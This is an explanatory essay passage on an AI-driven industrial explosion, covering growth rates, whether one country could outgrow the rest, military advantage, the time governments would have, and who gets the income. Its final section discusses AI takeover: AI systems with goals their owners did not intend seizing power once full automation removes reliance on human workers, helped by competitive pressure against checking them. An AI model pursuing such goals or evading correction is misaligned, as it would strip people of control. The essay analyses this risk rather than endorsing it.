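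Slow permits alone would not prevent rapid growth. In Binder's model, the economy still doubles about every year and a half with a two-year delay for buildings. A rough version of the same calculation gives a doubling time of a little over two years for a five-year delay. Waiting for a permit should slow growth even less than these figures suggest, because nobody has to buy the steel and concrete until the permit arrives. Forethought summarises Binder as saying that output could double about every year even under heavy regulation. That is believable for rules that cause delays, but not for rules that cap the number of robots or forbid new mines and power lines.

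Land could cause more conflict than permits. Binder's thin solar panels deliver 40 watts per square metre, so adding as much energy as the world uses now would cover about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden. The fifth doubling alone would cover another 7 million square kilometres, a little less than the area of Australia. Opposition could rise sharply once growth spread from empty deserts to farms and towns.

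Governments have sometimes given up useful technology. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while other countries kept theirs. But Germany lost far less by doing this than it would by falling several doublings behind, so the closure is weak evidence about how a country would act under that pressure. Governments can also act quickly. According to Binder, the United States temporarily restricted exports of the AI system Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

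An agreement to limit growth might also be easier to enforce than Binder suggests. An automated economy needs advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly, or nearly one, on the machines that print the finest ones. A few governments could therefore keep advanced chips from most other countries, at least until those countries developed their own. Rapid growth would also be hard to hide, because mines, power stations and factories are visible in satellite images. The difficult part would be getting the largest countries to agree.

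When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's podcast, he objected that Binder shows such growth is possible but says little about how likely it is. This criticism applies most strongly to politics, because Binder calculates growth rates from detailed data but bases his claim that "someone would say yes" on a general argument about incentives.

The likelihood of an industrial explosion depends on the chances that machines become able to do every industrial job, that at least one large country allows them to, and that the owners there reinvest heavily. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be about 34 percent. An industrial explosion could therefore be unlikely even if every step were more likely than not.

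### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Ten yearly doublings would multiply a country's output by 2^10, or 1,024. Growth of 3 percent a year for ten years would add only about a third, since 1.03^10 is 1.34.

Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output, about the American share today, and doubles its output every year while output elsewhere grows by 3 percent a year. In the table, world output starts at 100.

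| Year | Leading country | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 1 | 50 | 77 | 39% |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 3 | 200 | 82 | 71% |
| 5 | 800 | 87 | 90% |
| 10 | 25,600 | 101 | 99.6% |

The leader passes the rest of the world combined after about 1.7 years, when 25 × 2^*t* = 75 × 1.03^*t*. This assumes the leader starts at full speed. If its first doubling took four and a half years and its second took half as long, as in Binder's estimate of the changeover, it would pass the rest after about six and a half years.

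Other countries would probably automate too. If they also doubled every year but started two years after the leader, the leader's share would rise to 56 percent and then stay there, because countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. Davidson makes this point in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

A lead can keep widening if growth accelerates. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Suppose also that a rival of the same initial size follows the same path one year behind.

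| Time since the leader began (years) | Leader's doublings | Rival's doublings | Leader's output compared with rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 2 times |
| 3.0 | 4 | 2.2 | 3.4 times |
| 4.0 | 7 | 4 | 8 times |
| 4.5 | 10 | 5.3 | 26 times |

If such acceleration lasted long enough, Davidson argues, the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output. Without acting aggressively, it could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power for complete world domination. But Davidson concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only if it tried hard.

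This condition matters because companies normally sell their technology abroad and build factories where land and labour are available. Foreign governments could tax those factories, and foreign suppliers could demand a share of the profits. ASML, for example, could wait and deal with a rival. To keep the gains at home, the leading country's government would have to restrict trade severely, which would also cut the country off from useful suppliers.

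In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argued that even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, in developing AI, and if other countries did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. The reader expected secrets to leak much less once AI systems replaced the human researchers who knew them. But a small nation would have to import most of its minerals and equipment at first, which would give other countries a strong reason to impose such an embargo.

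Land also limits how long a leader could stay ahead on Earth. A country about the size of the United States, with 6 percent of the world's land, could collect at most about 370 terawatts if it covered all its land with Binder's panels. That is 20 times what the world uses now, but other countries could eventually collect far more on the remaining 94 percent. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to take over foreign land or the oceans, or move into space first.

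### Military power

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. An automated country would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a state with a small population could field more firepower than a much larger one without automated industry. Shulman expected doubling times to fall to months. If they fell to three months, the same two-year lead would mean 256 times the production.

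Older stocks of weapons would do little to soften the change. If weapons production doubled every year, each year's output would be about as large as everything the country had made before. A rival that stopped building could lose a decades-long lead within a few years.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought also expect a faster industrial explosion to give the leading nation a larger economic and military advantage. The commenter who thought a small nation could win went further, guessing that if everything happened 100 times faster than now, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a 50-year lead today. This assumes that a country could also design, test and build weapons 100 times faster. That seems very unlikely at first, when factories take months to build.

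A lead in production also doesn't guarantee usable power. A country with nuclear weapons could still threaten a rival that had 256 times as many drones, unless the rival had also built defences that worked. The danger may be greatest before the lead becomes overwhelming, because a country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack while it still had a chance.

### How much time would governments have?

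William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They call the resulting problems "grand challenges", which include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and races to claim resources in space. Governments would have to make decisions about these challenges in quick succession, and many of the decisions would be hard to reverse.

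If a century of change took ten years, a law that took two years to pass would come after 20 years' worth of change. Official statistics would also fall behind. The American government surveys businesses for its detailed input-output tables every five years, and an economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold between surveys.

AI systems could also help governments collect data, draft laws and negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that future AI could handle some of the challenges but argue that people can't always leave them to AI. Some choices, such as who controls the first automated armies, would come early and affect who made the later ones.

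Their argument depends mainly on AI speeding up research, which could happen well before factories multiply. Governments would have more warning of industrial growth alone. If the first doubling takes four to five years, a government that missed the start would still have time to notice it, though each later doubling would leave less time to respond.

### Who would get the income?

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply reduce labour's share of income but could raise or lower wages. Workers now receive very roughly 60 percent of income. If output grew 1,024-fold, total wages would still rise as long as workers' share stayed above 0.06 percent. In the simplest model, where machines and people can do all the same work, wages stay the same. They could fall if people and machines competed for scarce land and natural resources, because each worker would then have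 less to work with.

Wages might rise before they fell. Binder thinks the early boom could draw more people into factories, because companies would be short of workers until they had enough robots. But the prices of physical goods would also rise as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and materials. People who had already lost their office jobs could face higher prices with less income.

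Later on, governments could make everyone much richer with fairly modest taxes. If output rose tenfold and the population stayed the same, a 10 percent tax shared equally would give each person as much as today's output per person. This assumes that governments would choose to share the money and could tax owners who might move their factories abroad.

Binder doubts that they would have to. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given people some hold over their rulers. If machines filled both roles, he warns, every state could come to resemble a petrostate, whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore the public. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so this outcome is not inevitable. But Norway already had strong institutions, and it still needed its people to work.

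### Loss of control over AI

An AI system that wanted to take power from people today would still need them to run power stations, repair computers and make chips. Full automation would remove that need, so Forethought argues that a faster industrial explosion would make an AI takeover possible sooner. The argument depends on some AI systems having goals their owners did not intend, and on people failing to notice or correct this before handing over the machinery.

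Competition makes the second assumption more plausible. A country that stopped its automated factories for a year to check the AI systems running them could fall a doubling behind its rivals. Keeping people in charge of a few essential steps, such as chipmaking, would preserve some control but limit growth, so rivals would have a reason to automate those steps too.

In the comments under his repost, Grilo puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. He doesn't explain the figure there. Even if it is right, the danger could still be large, because full automation might take longer than ten years, and people could lose control of an automated economy without dying out.
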